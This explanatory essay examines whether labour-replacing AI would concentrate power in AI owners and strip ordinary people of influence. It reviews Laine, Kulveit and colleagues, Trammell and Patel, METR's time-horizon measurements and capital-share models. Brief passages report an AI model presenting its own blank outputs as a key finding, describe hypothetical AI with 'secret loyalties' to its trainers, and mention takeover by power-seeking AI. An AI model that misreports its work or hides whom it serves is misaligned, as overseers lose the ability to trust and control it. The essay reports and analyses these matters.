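# Power in the hands of AI owners, and what influence ordinary people would keep once AI does most things better

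## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some skilled work better than people, and many of its developers expect it to do most work better soon. Economists, philosophers and people inside the industry have begun to ask who would hold power then. One common answer is that economic and political power would go to the people who own or control the AI, and everyone else would lose the means to affect the wider world, whether by working, voting, persuading, or making art and ideas.

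A nurse in a public hospital belongs to a union that can call her and her colleagues out on strike, and the wards cannot run without them. She pays income tax, votes, and knocks on doors for a candidate at election time. She once wrote an article about night-shift staffing that a member of parliament quoted in a debate. Her work, taxes and vote give her leverage, which is a person's or group's ability to withhold something the powerful need. Her article and door-knocking are not leverage, because they work only if somebody listens.

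Now suppose the hospital can buy nursing from machines for less than her wage. A strike would cost it almost nothing. She has no salary to tax, so the government taxes the AI companies instead. She can still vote, but the government no longer needs her to be healthy, educated or content to pay its bills. If she writes another article, it competes with thousands that AI systems wrote that morning, many of them better. She could still do everything she does today, but according to the claim none of it would change anything.

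The claim depends on labour-replacing AI, meaning systems that do nearly all paid human work better or more cheaply, so that most human labour loses its market value. Nobody has built it yet, and expert opinion is close to useless for predicting when somebody will. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but gave even odds on automating all human occupations only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

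### Two claims that can come apart

Either half of the claim could be true without the other. For example, a country could give every citizen an equal, unsellable share in all the data centres, making everyone equally rich. AI systems could do the work, manage the common fund, and write better laws and songs than any citizen can, and people could fall into the habit of approving whatever the systems recommend. No owner would have gathered power, but a nurse would still make no difference to anything beyond her family and friends.

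The reverse is just as easy to imagine. Four companies could own all the advanced AI, and their founders could be richer than most states, but the companies could still compete hard and rent the same systems to anyone at the same price. A nurse with a good idea about night staffing could then start a company over a weekend, or a political party, and win. 80,000 Hours allows that if commercial competition stays strong, ordinary customers will get smarter and smarter models, which could even out differences in ability between people. AI might also make direct democracy more practical by making it easier to add up what millions of people want.

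This distinction affects which evidence is relevant and which remedies would help. Figures on who holds shares in AI companies help measure the concentration of power, but they hardly help us judge whether an outsider's article can still change what a parliament does. Giving every citizen an equal stake would greatly reduce that concentration but might do nothing for the nurse's influence.

People who make the claim usually argue that its two halves are causally linked. 80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme concentration: a small group uses AI to seize existing institutions, grows so wealthy that it can bypass them, or makes public information so unclear that most people can no longer understand what is happening and act together. Each makes the others easier. All three rest on how many people a large undertaking needs. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed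 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Whoever runs such an undertaking has to convince many people that it is good, or at least tolerable. With an AI workforce, leaders don't have to convince anybody, so they gain the power that workers lose.

Power is already unequally distributed. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so the vote on the list above is of little use to a nurse in one of those countries. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as one percent. The claim is that AI would concentrate power far beyond either share.

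### What it means to own AI

"AI owners" is shorthand for people who hold the equity, voting control or hardware of advanced AI, or who can direct it in practice, including heads of government. These are different powers, and different people can hold them.

Shareholding is a right to part of the profits. The nurse may well own shares in technology companies through a pension fund, which gives her a little income but no say over what any AI system does. Voting control is the power to choose a company's directors, and through them its chief executive. Some companies issue founders' shares that carry many votes each, so a founder with a small part of the equity can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Physical control of hardware belongs to whoever runs the data centres and can cut off the power. This may be a cloud company that owns none of the AI running on its machines. A government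 that can send police to a data centre also has some physical control.

Practical command means being able to give the systems an instruction and have them carry it out. Formal titles may not show who has it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, in a United States that has merged its AI projects under a council of officials and executives. Apex holds only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 in the story, its executives and those of one rival company steer every major decision without needing to win a vote, because their systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The scenario doesn't show that this outcome is likely, but it does show why a list of shareholders could miss the people with practical command.

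### Three ways to make a difference

Individual political agency is a person's ability to change what happens beyond their own circle, alone or as part of a group. The phrase covers at least three abilities, and AI might damage one without affecting another.

Sometimes one person decides an outcome alone, though most people get few such chances in a lifetime. For example, a nurse reports that a colleague is falsifying drug charts, and the ward closes. Or an officer refuses an order to fire on a crowd, and no one carries it out.

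A person usually has influence by contributing to a group that decides. One vote among ten million almost never breaks a tie, and one nurse who stays at home is not a strike. The serious version of the claim is that groups of ordinary people would stop deciding things too, because nobody would need what they can withhold together. The weaker version, that a typical citizen could not settle a national question alone, is already true and has little to do with AI.

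People can also have influence by starting an idea that spreads. The member of parliament who quoted the nurse's article did not need her labour and may not have known her name. This kind of influence does not depend on leverage, so losing her job would not by itself end it. The threat to it is competition from machines that write more and perhaps better.

Keeping these apart helps in assessing an argument from Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a blog post that mostly makes fun of the worry. The post argues that if the next few years were the last chance to get rich, they would also be the last chance to change the world, since anyone able to change it could find someone willing to pay them to do so, or to refrain. This reasoning works fairly well for a lone inventor but not for voters, who cannot legally sell their ballots and would get very little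 for a single one anyway. Majorities could therefore still govern in a world where no newcomer can grow rich.

All of this assumes that AI does what its controllers intend. 80,000 Hours ranks a takeover by power-seeking AI systems above every other problem on its list, and if that happened, the question of which people hold power would no longer arise. The assumption does not mean that the controllers are kind or united, or that the official controller is the real one. For example, 80,000 Hours also describes "secret loyalties", where an AI system appears to serve the army that bought it but actually serves whoever trained it. Such a system still fits the assumption, because it does what its real controller intends.

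### How close AI is in late 2026

The best-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. In March 2025 Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the best model at about 50 minutes, with the figure doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The growth rate deserves more trust than the horizons themselves,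 because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates (Faisal, 2026). When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes its established suite as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in self-contained problems that a computer can mark, and warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs, including nursing, involve other people, background knowledge that a newcomer lacks, and results that no program can score.

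The models still fall short on that messier sort of work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer than those of a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own staff's work, from graphic design to planning research, and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In October 2026 the two leading models met 65 percent of that standard on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. One model allowed so little text in a pilot experiment that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported the blanks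 as a key finding about what AI can do. Yet Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because a model now does it acceptably most of the time. After a further round that included newer models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer than those of the tasks AI handles in the two companies' daily work. Naam had no comparable figures from Anthropic, so the gap at the front of the field may be smaller. Either way, labour-replacing AI is not here, but it is getting closer fast enough to make the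 question a practical one.

### How the debate got here

The current argument took shape in December 2024, when the writer Rudolf Laine argued in an essay that most people's influence comes from their labour and would disappear when their labour lost its value. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors used the term "gradual disempowerment" for people's slow loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. Later that year Luke Drago and Laine coined "the intelligence curse" for the loss of incentives to invest in people once AI produces the wealth.

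The idea then became slang, as people in Silicon Valley began to joke, some nervously, about having so many years left to "escape the permanent underclass". The Chinese finance publication 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A frightening idea is going round Silicon Valley"), traces the phrase to 1960s America, where it described factory workers whom post-war automation had left behind. It now refers to a future in which AI replaces human labour completely and everyone's class position freezes at that moment. The rich set superintelligent systems to earn for them, and the rest live on welfare. The word "permanent" is important because it describes lock-in, a distribution of power that people can no longer change from within, which is a much stronger prediction than high inequality.

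Astral Codex Ten argues that the slogan exploits the fears of people who are already comfortable. It argues that few possible futures lie between human extinction and plenty for all, and that even in those the merely well-off would do very well. It cites the pledge by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, to give away a tenth of his wealth, and concludes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of his galaxies. This is a fair, if flippant, reply to the fear of poverty. But it doesn't address the second half of the claim, because someone who lives on a gift has nothing to withhold from the giver.

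By the autumn of 2026 the subject had reached general readers. In their September essay *The End Of Upward Mobility*, the economist Milanović (2026) and the historian Nils Gilman presented AI as a threat to meritocracy. Jasmine Sun interviewed engineers, researchers and founders for a guest essay in the *New York Times* and found them far gloomier about jobs in private than when they were being recorded. Her interviews are decent evidence of what insiders fear, but insiders have no special knowledge of how parliaments or armies would respond.

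格隆 retells Sun's essay and objects that AI may ruin elites as well as ordinary people. Established elites depend on private information, control of distribution and the size of their organisations, and 格隆 argues that AI is eroding all three, so everyone may end up equally useless. The homework-help company Chegg, for example, has lost more than 99.5 percent of its peak market value. Such losses are real, but the owners of the machines can still gain power while older elites lose it. The same article reports that the big cloud companies are spending over $320 billion on computing.

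## The argument that most people's influence comes from their labour

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) considers what will follow once AI that can replace human labour arrives. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He concludes that money will buy results far better than it does now, and that people without money will find it far harder to get anything done in the wider world. He also thinks radical measures to make everyone equal are unlikely, so whoever is ahead when that AI arrives will probably stay ahead.

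He uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres, software and other productive things that people have built, and the money that can buy them. He expects money to outlast human work because traders need prices to learn what things are worth to one another. Only a single AI planning the whole economy could do without prices.

### Money buys talent badly, for now

A rich person can buy a factory much more easily than a brilliant team. Laine compares the rocket companies Blue Origin and SpaceX. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he started Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX existed. By late 2024 Blue Origin had about 11,000 employees and SpaceX about 13,000, yet SpaceX was far ahead. Laine credits its intense culture and exceptional people. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

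The rocket comparison is weaker than it looks. One reader objected that SpaceX never had less money than Blue Origin, although more of SpaceX's money came with obligations to investors and customers. Drago and Laine (2025) left the example out of *The Intelligence Curse* when they revised the essay four months later.

Talent is rare, and it is hard to judge unless you have some yourself, so rich buyers all compete for the few people whose success is already public. The best people are also often unwilling to work for them, because they care more about a vision or a discipline than about pay. AI would remove all these obstacles to hiring talent. Anyone with enough chips could copy one excellent AI researcher as often as they liked, and competition between the copies would push the price down. An AI mathematician would also do the dull proofs that human mathematicians turn down.

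If labour-replacing AI arrives, most of this follows almost by definition, though today's rich would not necessarily win. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Google fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic even though it invented the transformer (the design behind modern language models), owns DeepMind, builds its own AI chips and has enormous amounts of cash. This is a good example of an incumbent losing to upstarts, but the upstarts won with scarce human researchers, an advantage that Laine expects to disappear.

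Another commenter raises a stronger objection. If every firm can rent the same brilliant researcher, brilliance no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others. The advantage goes to whoever owns the next scarce resource, perhaps electricity, land or chips. The owner of a power station might do very well while someone with the same wealth in cash did badly, so capital as a whole could gain even if many of today's capitalists lost out.

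Wealth might also matter less than control over AI systems. A chief executive whose AI systems obey only him has little reason to resign just because the board has a legal right to dismiss him. Some of Laine's readers thought that being on good terms with whoever directs the AI would matter more than owning shares in it. This would make his title wrong, but it would hardly help a nurse with neither shares nor connections. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that if property rights do hold, how much income goes to owners depends on whether capital can keep adding value as it accumulates.

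### Why the powerful look after people

States have treated their people better over the past few centuries, and Laine offers three explanations. Enlightenment ideas gave individuals more moral weight. Industrial wealth made it possible to help the poor without going bankrupt. States also had an incentive to treat people well, because they needed skilled workers, inventors and prosperous customers to compete with their neighbours, and could not ignore a strike in an important industry or a mutinous army. AI would add to the wealth and affect morals unpredictably, but it would remove the incentive to treat people well.

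Laine does not expect feudalism to return. Feudal lords gained by taking as much from the peasants as the peasants could survive losing, but a population that produces nothing is not worth exploiting. States would put spending on machines ahead of spending on these people.

Drago and Laine extend the argument to every powerful organisation. They argue that such organisations look after people only because people bring in money or can threaten the leaders' hold on power, by voting or by revolt. Technology companies offered programmers free gourmet meals and did their laundry because the programmers could leave for a competitor, a reason that disappears once AI writes the software. They expect office firms first to stop hiring juniors, then to lay people off from the bottom upwards, until a few companies do without even a chief executive.

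Governments would then depend on taxes from AI companies, much as oil states depend on oil revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether government revenues come to look more like an oil state's, which would be one visible sign of the change their theory describes.

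According to this argument, the lost incentive to invest in people would affect even the jobs that people want to keep human. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, for example, but parents without wages could not pay one, and a state that gains nothing from educated citizens has little reason to fund schools. Companies would not need the public as customers either. They could sell energy, land, chips and robots to one another and build whatever their owners wanted, such as a settlement on Mars, so much of the economy would not involve ordinary consumers. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind a country that spent the money on more machines.

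The argument is more convincing about money than about votes. Most pensioners do no paid work and could not strike, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But those democracies still need other people's labour, so the example doesn't show that votes would be enough without it. Drago and Laine count voting as a source of power, and they conclude that escaping the intelligence curse probably requires democracy. In an autocracy, people whose labour was no longer needed would have only the threat of revolt, which Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to end.

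It is hard to know what makes votes effective, but one reason a government leaves office after losing an election is that officials, police officers and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. If AI does their jobs, whether the result takes effect depends on whose orders the AI systems follow.

### The routes from nothing to great influence

Leverage mostly belongs to groups, but Laine is at least as worried about the prospects of individual outsiders who start with nothing and try to change the world. He thinks they matter because people who already have power seldom want large changes. He goes through the careers in which outsiders have changed the world and concludes that replacing labour with AI would make success harder in each.

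So far, AI has made it easier to found a company, because it lets a small team do the work of a large one. Later, an investor might fund hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI, without human founders. Human entrepreneurs would last longer if AI systems remained tools that need people to direct them, but Laine thinks this is unlikely.

In 2024 he expected human achievement to end first in the hard sciences, within a few years, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers.

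Intellectuals' influence is a little better protected. John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek did technical economics, but their great influence came from the worldviews they promoted, and evaluating a worldview takes moral judgement as well as logic. Laine worries that AI could dilute this influence. Ideologies have power partly because they are works of genius and genius is rare, so if AI produces thousands of them, perhaps none will stand out, and certainly no human one.

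Laine thinks AI would affect politics less than any other career. Most people probably want a human in the job, and politicians write the rules about who may do what. AI could also make campaigning cheaper for newcomers, but richer candidates would gain if expensive systems were much better than cheap ones. Charming AI-generated characters might change all of this. Laine also cynically advises people with political skill to join an organisation outside government, where they have fewer rivals, and wait. He expects that once AI employees supply the expertise, being able to win internal power struggles will be more valuable than knowing the subject.

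Laine thinks no soldier has risen to great power by conquest since Napoleon because modern armies need a huge industrial base. AI might reopen this route in an ugly form. A coup would need fewer willing people, but the army's owners could control it more tightly by writing permissions into its software. Laine does not know which effect would be stronger. A rebel might also win power with cheap drones and new tactics, though Laine does not welcome that possibility.

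The argument covers religion in only two sentences. Rising within an existing church is like politics, and founding a new one is like intellectual work. Like intellectuals, a new prophet would therefore have to compete with a huge number of AI-generated ideas.

Laine's verdicts on these six very different routes are informed hunches, and he offers no data for them. He also understates the importance of his exception for politics. If an unknown person can still win office, and officeholders still write the rules, a newcomer could use the law to reopen some of the other routes, for example by reserving certain decisions for humans.

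Some readers disputed the idea that the social order would freeze. One commenter wrote that Roman emperors, medieval lords and the industrialists of America's Gilded Age all thought their systems would last, but technological change ended them. This is decent evidence against permanence. But earlier technologies created a need for new kinds of people, which let outsiders gain influence, and Laine agrees that industrialisation and the internet were very good for human ambition. When machines do all the work, an upheaval could replace one set of owners with another without changing anyone else's position.

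People might also enhance themselves, with implants or by running copies of their minds on computers. Laine ends his essay on roughly this hope, expecting that people will eventually have to augment themselves to keep up. A commenter objected that clever people can now use their intelligence to make money, but if enhancement is for sale, the rich will buy intelligence and have both. Nobody can yet buy such an enhancement, so its price and effect are guesses.

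### Could voters choose equality?

Laine doubts that governments would even out ownership by choice. He relies mainly on *The Great Leveler*, in which the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only total war, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced inequality. Laine adds that countries and companies racing to use AI will all court people with capital and give redistribution a low priority. The one exception he allows is a new mass movement that grows very fast, since people without jobs would have all day for politics and AI might help them organise.

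Scott Alexander (2025), who writes Astral Codex Ten, is more hopeful about voters. He imagines a world with several rival AI companies, or many small institutions with their own AI, where nobody can gather enough powerful allies for a coup and elections still matter. Voters who tolerated billionaires while growth depended on capitalism might be less generous towards billionaires who are immortal and no longer work, and could tax them until the return on capital fell below the economy's growth rate.

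The arithmetic works. If a fortune earns 3 percent a year after tax while the economy grows by 5 percent, the fortune halves relative to the economy in about 36 years, even if the owner spends nothing. Alexander calls eventual equality by this route "pretty likely". But it would need a tax that the rich could not escape or repeal for decades. It also assumes that elections work, which is a large part of what Laine's argument puts in doubt.

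Redistribution chosen by voters would also be limited to their own country. Only about 13 percent of the world's people live in liberal democracies, by Laine's figures. Even a generous country would find it politically difficult to share its AI income with foreigners, and it would have less reason to let them in, because the main case for immigration is the work immigrants do. People born elsewhere could therefore miss out on equality even if voters in liberal democracies chose it.

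### Losing influence without an oligarch

Some people come out ahead in Laine's account. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a similar outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), but theirs doesn't require anyone to seize power or even want it. They observe that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests reasonably well, and ask what keeps them doing so.

People have some explicit control over institutions through voting and choosing what to buy. The rest of their influence is implicit, and they have it because institutions can't run without them. For example, a ministry staffed by human clerks has trouble carrying out an order that most of the clerks find monstrous, even though no law gives them a veto. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, this implicit control disappears because the clerks are gone. Explicit control may formally survive but still weaken. People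 can keep voting for a government whose business they no longer understand, or keep shopping with a shrinking share of all the money.

Kulveit and colleagues add that a loss of influence in one area makes losses elsewhere more likely. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend. If AI companies come to supply most of a state's revenue, its government has a reason to write laws that suit them, and those laws bring the companies more revenue. A group that loses economic power can normally turn to politics for help, as unions did, but this fails if the group is losing political power at the same time and for the same reason.

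They also distinguish two outcomes that are often confused in the debate. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get even what they need to live.

This reasoning supports the claim that ordinary people would lose influence more strongly than the claim that AI owners would gain it. Owners who approve whatever their systems recommend could lose influence too. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and was accepted as a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference. The argument does not include measurements of how strong any of these effects would be.

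In the most detailed criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that every feedback loop in the account speeds up the decline. People appear as onlookers while their institutions drift away from them, but real people form a view of what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

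Jedlička thinks people whose living depends on the AI industry and people it has displaced could form two hostile blocs, unless redistribution, protected jobs or similar measures soften the losses. Jedlička also considers a more peaceful settlement possible. Fear of what is coming could start the conflict well before the technology is ready, which is the "social singularity" of the title. Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that the loss would be global. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's ruling party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies largely on voluntary rules, so the outcomes should differ.

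The criticism is right that a quiet slide is unlikely. But the examples show people resisting, which is easier than winning. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed scripts. Strikes are strongest before AI can replace workers, so these cases are better evidence about the fight over the transition than about what anyone could do after it. Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-equipped security force would hold off a revolution. They do assume this, but nobody has evidence for the opposite assumption either.

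Uneven adoption is the stronger objection. If some countries deliberately keep people in charge, the loss of influence is not universal and others can copy them. Drago and Laine would answer that states cannot freely choose how they are organised, because they have to keep up with their rivals. They argue that in the industrial age, countries gained a competitive advantage by educating and freeing their people. With labour-replacing AI, doing so might put them at a disadvantage, though how much of one would depend on how close the rivalry was.

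### Comfort and influence

In Laine's best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal and very static Norway. Machines replace oil as the source of income, which reaches everyone and lets them live well. People compete for standing among their friends and within their own class, but nothing they do affects anything beyond those circles. Families trace their importance to an uncle who worked at OpenAI, as noble families once did to an ancestor who fought at Bosworth Field. In a worse case, AI trillionaires hold power that nobody can check.

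Many people read this as a warning about poverty or a tip about savings, and Alexander aimed his joke about owning a moon at well-off people in Silicon Valley who had taken it that way. In January 2026 he restated the case without the jokes in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could live as well as they do now if charity and government together redistributed 1 percent of all wealth. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

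Alexander also rejects the idea that employees of AI companies would become a ruling class. He says their main advantage is company stock, and anyone can buy shares in Google, or in Amazon and Microsoft, which hold stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. He accepts that workers in the first industries to be automated could have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

This is a strong reply to the fear of poverty, although it relies on the rich, or the governments that tax them, staying about as generous as they are now. Laine had already granted most of it. His calculation assumes that American billionaires set aside 1 percent of their wealth for people abroad. Their fortunes would have to grow about 70,000-fold before that came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. That is about sixteen doublings, so an economy that doubled every few months would get there in a few years.

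After the essay spread, Laine added a note at the top complaining that many readers had taken "capital" to mean only money, or had thought his main concern was inequality between people. He had meant to write about humanity's collective position, the chance of social change, and human agency. He told one critic in the comments that he was not really interested in whether people should save for AGI.

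So he and Alexander disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Open Thread 415* Alexander calls gradual disempowerment, coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy serious concerns, and says they have more to do with democracy, freedom and the meaning of life than with personal wealth. But he disputes that getting rich is a sensible response to them.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the futures in which oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty. He gives no argument for why this range of futures would be so small, and he sorts futures by how well people live. The probability that people end up without influence could be high even if the probability that they end up poor is close to zero.

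In reply to the hope of abundance, Drago and Laine argue that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any long-term arrangement in which they have no power. Without power, the comfortable citizens of Laine's Norway could lose their income whenever those who control the machines changed their minds.

### Which premises are evidence and which are guesses

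Researchers can already check some of the argument, including the claims that money has trouble buying talent and that states and firms have treated people well partly because they needed them. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the improvement in how people were treated came from need and how much from moral ideas or wealth, and Laine later named this among the big open questions about his essay. His pessimism about redistribution also has historical evidence behind it, but all of that evidence comes from societies that depended on human work.

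The claim that money would easily buy AI talent holds only if labour-replacing AI arrives. Laine's predictions about founders, thinkers, generals and prophets are guesses, and he hedges most of them. The claim of permanence is a bolder guess, because it covers every later technology as well as this one. The feedback between economy, culture and state is plausible, but its strength is unknown.

Most of the disagreement would shrink if we knew whether voters can still influence a state that does not need their work. If they can, Alexander's taxes are possible and the Norwegian outcome need not be so static. Otherwise, equal votes would protect people only as long as the powerful chose to count them. Governments that have relied on oil revenue for decades already provide some evidence.

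## Economic models of who would receive the income

If people's influence comes largely from their work, it matters how much of a country's income would still go to workers once machines can do their jobs. Economists split total income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. Whether the capital share rises as machines accumulate depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If firms use 2 percent more machinery per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, the elasticity is 2.

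### What happens when machines pile up

The standard formula for an economy's output is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r), so choosing r fixes it. If firms pay for capital and labour according to what one more unit of each would add to output, the capital share is

aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

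If a is 1/3 and there is one unit each of labour and capital, owners get a third of the income. Suppose capital then grows to 100 units while the workforce stays the same.

| Elasticity | Capital | Output | Total wages | Capital share | Output if all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.493 | 1.485 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 33% | 0.11 |
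| 2 | 100 | 16 | 2.667 | 83% | 11.1 |

If owners had a hundred times as much capital, their share of income would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would earn almost nothing from their capital because extra machines would be of little use without extra people. A hospital with one nurse, for example, gets little out of its hundredth ventilator but would pay a great deal for a second nurse. At an elasticity of 1, the capital share would stay at a third. At 2, the extra machines would stay useful without extra people, and the owners would take most of the income.

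Wages rise in both cases, and they rise more at the higher elasticity, because output grows so much. Workers can therefore get richer even as labour's share of income shrinks.

The last column roughly measures workers' leverage. At an elasticity of 0.5, a strike by every worker stops all production, however much capital there is. At an elasticity of 2, the same strike cuts output by 89 percent when there is one unit of capital, 31 percent when there are 100, and 4 percent when there are 10,000. With 10,000 units, workers would earn 34 times their original wage, but a strike would barely reduce production.

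### Piketty's argument, past and future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth gaps tend to widen from generation to generation unless redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts them. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. But these advantages widen income gaps indefinitely only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. If it is below 1, the savings of the rich push down the return on capital and push up wages.

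In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. They have plenty of evidence about the past. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not replace labour easily, at least in the United States. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. And if machines could have multiplied without more workers, each improvement in them should have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

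Piketty's main evidence for a high elasticity was that Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century, and their capital shares dipped too. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite work showing that the pattern reverses after corrections for housing, depreciation and prices. I think Trammell and Patel have the better argument here, because two countries over a few decades are weak evidence for a general law.

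Trammell and Patel base their claim about the future on reasoning, because nobody can estimate the elasticity for machines that do not exist yet. Once machines can do every job, an additional machine can be useful without an additional worker. Their argument holds even if some human jobs remain, as long as each has a machine-made alternative that customers regard as a fairly close substitute. They expect capital's share of income to head towards 100 percent, but allow that wages might still be very high.

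### Why the gaps would go on widening

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, citing a bank's report that is no longer online.) If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini of 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

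But people hold different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, usually their own homes. Company shares would gain much more value than cheap houses, which aren't used to build or run robots. The coefficient for shares is probably well over 0.9. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Privately held companies, which most small investors cannot buy into, have grown from 8 to 19 percent of US corporate capital since 2000.

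If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising because the rich will probably save a larger fraction and earn higher returns. Suppose two families live entirely off investments that return 8 percent a year. One reinvests three-quarters of its income, so its fortune grows by 6 percent a year. The other reinvests half, so its fortune grows by 4 percent. Over 100 years, the ratio between their fortunes grows by a factor of (1.06/1.04)^100, or about 6.7. If the first family began ten times richer than the second, it would end up about 67 times richer.

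Today new founders regularly become richer than families with old fortunes, and heirs waste what they inherit. Trammell and Patel think automation would stop new founders from overtaking these families, because the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that somebody already owns. Trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital could limit the waste. Trammell and Patel conclude that little short of a progressive global tax on capital would contain wealth inequality.

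Poor countries would lose out similarly. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing machinery and methods that made their underused workers more productive. If workers add little to production, a country's income depends on the capital it already has. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

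### If some tasks stay hard to automate

A single elasticity for the whole economy doesn't show which jobs machines can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The economy needs all the tasks, so an abundance of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

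Wages then depend on how fast automation advances relative to the building of machines. For example, suppose each machine does the work of one person and there are three machines for every worker. While machines can do fewer than three-quarters of the tasks, people are scarce in the remaining ones and earn more than a machine costs to rent. Past three-quarters, there are too many people for the remaining tasks. Some have to take work that machines can also do, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to the machine's rental price. If owners build machines until there are nine for every worker, the threshold rises to nine-tenths.

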